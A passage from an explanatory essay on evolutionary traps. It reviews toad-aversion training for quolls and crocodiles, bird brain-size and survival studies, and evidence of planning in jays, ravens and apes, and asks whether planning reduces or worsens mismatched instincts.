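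The untrained females survived better than the untrained males. Females sniff a large unfamiliar frog before deciding what to do, while males tend to bite first. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that the females' caution may let them survive the encounter and learn from it. If so, the sexes differ more in boldness than in ability to learn.

*Out of the frying pan* (2018) describes a second release, in which researchers moved 29 quolls from an island without toads or large predators to Kakadu National Park. Toads killed almost all of the seven untrained quolls within three days. The 22 trained quolls lived longer, and some mated, but dingoes killed a significant proportion of them. Learning to avoid toads gave them little protection from dingoes, and although they had also received some training about predators, it worked much less well than the toad training.

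*Avoiding the last supper* used genetic tests to identify the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls in Kakadu, and found that children and grandchildren of females trained to avoid toads had survived where toads lived. The tests can't show how the young came to avoid toads. They may have learned it from their mothers, inherited a reluctance to attack toads, or become sick from a small toad before meeting a large one.

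Training wild populations has proved much harder. In *Safeguarding the northern quoll*, Indigo (2020) made sausages of toad meat and the same chemical and set them out for wild quolls in the Kimberley, Western Australia, before the toads got there. The sausages worked in captivity, where quolls that had been offered one spent 37 seconds on average interacting with a live toad, compared with 92 seconds for quolls offered beef. But in the field trial, quoll populations at both baited and unbaited sites went extinct after the toads arrived.

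The baiting records suggest why. Cameras identified 70 quolls at the bait stations, though some may be the same animal counted in different months. Twenty-four came only when the bait had gone, and 15 never took a bait. Indigo estimated that 41% to 68% of the 31 that ate a sausage learned to avoid toads. That is 13 to 21 animals, or at most 30% of the visitors. Every sausage also held the same dose, set for a 200-gram female, so an 815-gram male got about a quarter as much for his weight. Males were the most likely to attack. The aversion also seemed to fade within four or five months if the quolls met no toads.

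*Effects of learning and adaptation on population viability* (2021) simulated when training quolls to avoid toads would save a population. Training reduced the risk of extinction only if trained mothers taught more than 70% of their young to avoid toads and the inborn tendency to avoid them was only weakly heritable. Nobody has shown that quoll mothers teach their young to avoid toads.

Freshwater crocodiles also die from eating toads, but baiting has worked better with them. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, hung 2,395 toad carcasses over the water in four gorge systems in the Kimberley. They had removed the poisonous parts and injected lithium chloride, which experimenters also use to make rats avoid their pellets. Over five nights the crocodiles learned to refuse toad but kept eating chicken,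 so they weren't just full. Many crocodiles then died at an unbaited site, but not at baited sites nearby.

The researchers left only one site unbaited because they thought it wrong to let more crocodiles die. This makes it hard to separate the effect of baiting from other differences between the sites. The crocodiles were probably easier to reach than the quolls, since the dry season had crowded them into shrinking pools and the researchers provided at least one bait station for every two animals.

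Quolls and crocodiles could always learn to avoid toads, but people had to supply a first toad that made the animal sick without killing it. This learning didn't need planning, because an animal with a taste aversion doesn't have to compare the results of eating and not eating. The two cases are therefore good evidence that learning can correct an error, but they aren't evidence about whether planners err more or less.

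### Brain size and survival

Comparisons between birds offer broader evidence, because biologists have measured the brains of a great many species. The usual idea, called the cognitive buffer hypothesis, is that a large brain helps an animal survive by letting it respond flexibly to trouble. Large animals have large brains regardless of how they use them, so biologists usually measure how much bigger a brain is than expected for the animal's body size.

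Daniel Sol and colleagues reported in 2007 that bird species with relatively large brains have lower adult death rates in the wild, as one would expect if brains correct errors. But long-lived animals also have more time to use what they learn, as in the sampling example, so long life may favour large brains as well as result from them. The death rates also came from natural populations in general, where most birds die from hunger, cold or predators rather than from misleading cues.

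Cars are new, so a bird's inherited responses to approaching danger may not suit them. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, studied 3,521 birds of 251 species that people had brought to a taxidermist, mostly from one part of Denmark. Erritzøe recorded each bird's cause of death and weighed its brain. Relative to body size, birds killed by traffic had smaller brains than the others. Their livers, hearts and lungs were not significantly different, so small size or poor health in general doesn't seem to explain the result. It held when the researchers left out birds that hunters had shot, and the analysis allowed for species, age and sex.

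The study reports that the share of birds killed by traffic fell from 60% among those with the smallest relative brains to zero among those with the largest. This makes the effect look very large, but few birds are at those extremes. The fitted slope is −0.353 per unit of the logarithm of brain mass, with a standard error of 0.081. If the slope gives the change in probability, a brain 10% heavier than expected lowers a bird's chance of being a traffic victim by about 1.5 percentage points if the researchers used base-10 logarithms, or 3.4 if they used natural logarithms. The average chance in the sample was about 20%.

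Møller and Erritzøe compared birds killed by cars with birds that died in other ways, though they call the second group survivors. They found that cars account for a smaller share of deaths among large-brained birds, which could also happen if those birds die more often of something else. They estimate that traffic kills only about 0.1% of the world's birds each year, so even a real advantage in avoiding cars would change overall survival very little.

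*Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* found a similar but more conditional result in Finland. It compared the skulls of small birds that pygmy owls had caught with those of birds they hadn't, using 486 birds from two winters. The two groups differed in skull size by 2% to 7%, and larger skulls were associated with escaping the owls only when the risk of predation was high. Birds with bigger heads may feed better and be in better condition, and small heads were more common in poor habitats and hard years. Poor nutrition during growth could therefore cause both a small brain and a slow escape.

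Brain size made no clear difference in cities, another new environment. *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds* found no significant link between relative brain mass and living in towns in any of seven European cities. In the fullest data, from Oslo, the estimated link was slightly negative. Birds that are common in the surrounding country are also common in town. Studies that found larger brains in urban birds may reflect a tendency for adaptable species to be common everywhere.

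How often a bird species innovates may be a better guide to its extinction risk than its brain size. Simon Ducatez and colleagues gathered more than 3,800 reports of wild birds getting food in new ways, and reported in 2020 that more innovative species face a lower risk of extinction, mainly because they cope better with changes to habitat. People have fewer chances to see a scarce bird try something new, so these counts need correcting for how closely people watch each species. An innovation such as opening a milk bottle may also come from trial and error rather than planning.

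Brain size is a flawed measure of planning because two brains of equal mass can differ greatly in what they can do. According to the commentary *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and more of those neurons are in the forebrain. The size of particular brain regions also predicts little. *Comparative Analysis of Classic Brain Component Sizes in Relation to Flightiness* looked for a link with how close birds let people come before flying off, an error that wastes energy when the people are harmless. Species with larger forebrains seemed to let people come closer, as they would if they learned that people are no threat, but the relation was too weak to support a firm conclusion.

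| Comparison | Result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Adult death rates across bird species | Lower with larger brains | Long life may favour large brains |
| Road deaths in Denmark | Fewer with larger brains | All the birds compared were dead |
| Owl attacks in Finland | Fewer with larger skulls, at high risk only | Body condition |
| Living in seven cities | No clear relation | Common species do well everywhere |
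| Extinction risk | Lower in innovative species | Scarce species get less attention |

None of these studies found that birds with larger brains or better learning die more, so the evidence slightly favours the idea that cognition reduces errors. But the effects are small or easy to explain in other ways, and only the studies of road deaths and city living directly concern conditions that birds' ancestors never met.

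### Which animals plan

The best evidence that animals other than humans plan for later needs comes from captivity. In an experiment that Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published in 2007, western scrub jays learned that they would get breakfast if they woke in one room and none if they woke in another. When the researchers unexpectedly gave them nuts to store one evening, the jays put more of them in the room without breakfast. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would carry a useful tool away and bring it back hours later, sometimes the next morning, to get food. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens would choose a tool for a puzzle box that wasn't there and keep it for up to 17 hours.

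Critics doubt that all of this is planning. In 2018 Johan Lind showed that a computer model that learns only by association can reproduce results like those from the apes and ravens. In the model, the tool becomes valuable in itself because it has often led to food, so the animal picks it without comparing future results. The jay experiment is harder to explain this way, since nobody had rewarded the birds for storing food in the hungry room.

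Jays, ravens and apes are therefore the animals to check for traps that involve planning, but no clear case has turned up. Nobody has shown that the mayflies, jewel beetles, buntings or penguins in known traps compare predicted results before they act. Apes may even be better than most animals at escaping traps. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* mentions primates that have learned to deactivate snares, though they could have learned this without planning.

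The lack of known cases of planning animals caught in traps is weak evidence that planners avoid traps. Biologists have mostly studied traps in insects and songbirds, and few species have shown convincing signs of planning, so few such cases would be expected even if planners were vulnerable.

### Planners that change their own surroundings

Everything so far is compatible with the view that planning makes divergence worse. Planning may reduce familiar errors, such as walking in front of a predator, while letting an animal create conditions its proxies did not evolve under. On this view, a planner does better until it has changed its environment too much, and comparisons of birds' survival would miss the damage because birds change their environment so little.

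Suppose that an animal with fixed responses loses 10% of its fitness to familiar errors, and that planning cuts this to 5%. The planner also changes its surroundings, and in some generations one of its drives stops serving fitness and costs it a further 40%. If that happens in one generation in ten, the planner loses about 9% on average and still does slightly better than the animal with fixed responses. If it happens in one in five, the planner loses about 13% and does worse. So planning can reduce the loss in most generations and still increase the average loss. A researcher who followed this planner for only a few generations would probably conclude that planning helps.

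Humans are the obvious example, since they use contraception and overeat cheap sugar. They are also the only species to have changed its surroundings this much by planning, and their population has grown enormously in the process. Whether that counts for or against the reply depends on how fitness is measured, which Cannell and his critics disagree about. Ravens and scrub jays don't help much to settle the question, because storing nuts for the morning barely changes their surroundings.

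Animals can also create new conditions without planning. Army ants in a mill produce the false trail that they follow, and gannets changed their own diet by learning to follow boats, though people supplied the boats. Both got into trouble with no sign of planning. Planning mostly adds speed and range, since a planner can reach a new situation on purpose, and can reach the next one before selection has adjusted its drives to the last.

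Learning can also slow that adjustment. *Effects of learning and adaptation on population viability* simulated quolls whose mothers could teach them to avoid toads. This teaching weakened selection for an inborn aversion, because taught quolls survived with or without it. Where mothers taught more than 70% of their young, teaching could keep the population alive until the inborn aversion had spread. But a simpler model in the same study showed that above a critical rate of teaching, the inborn aversion stops spreading. Such a population would lose few quolls to toads while mothers kept teaching, but would be almost as vulnerable as before if one generation went untaught.
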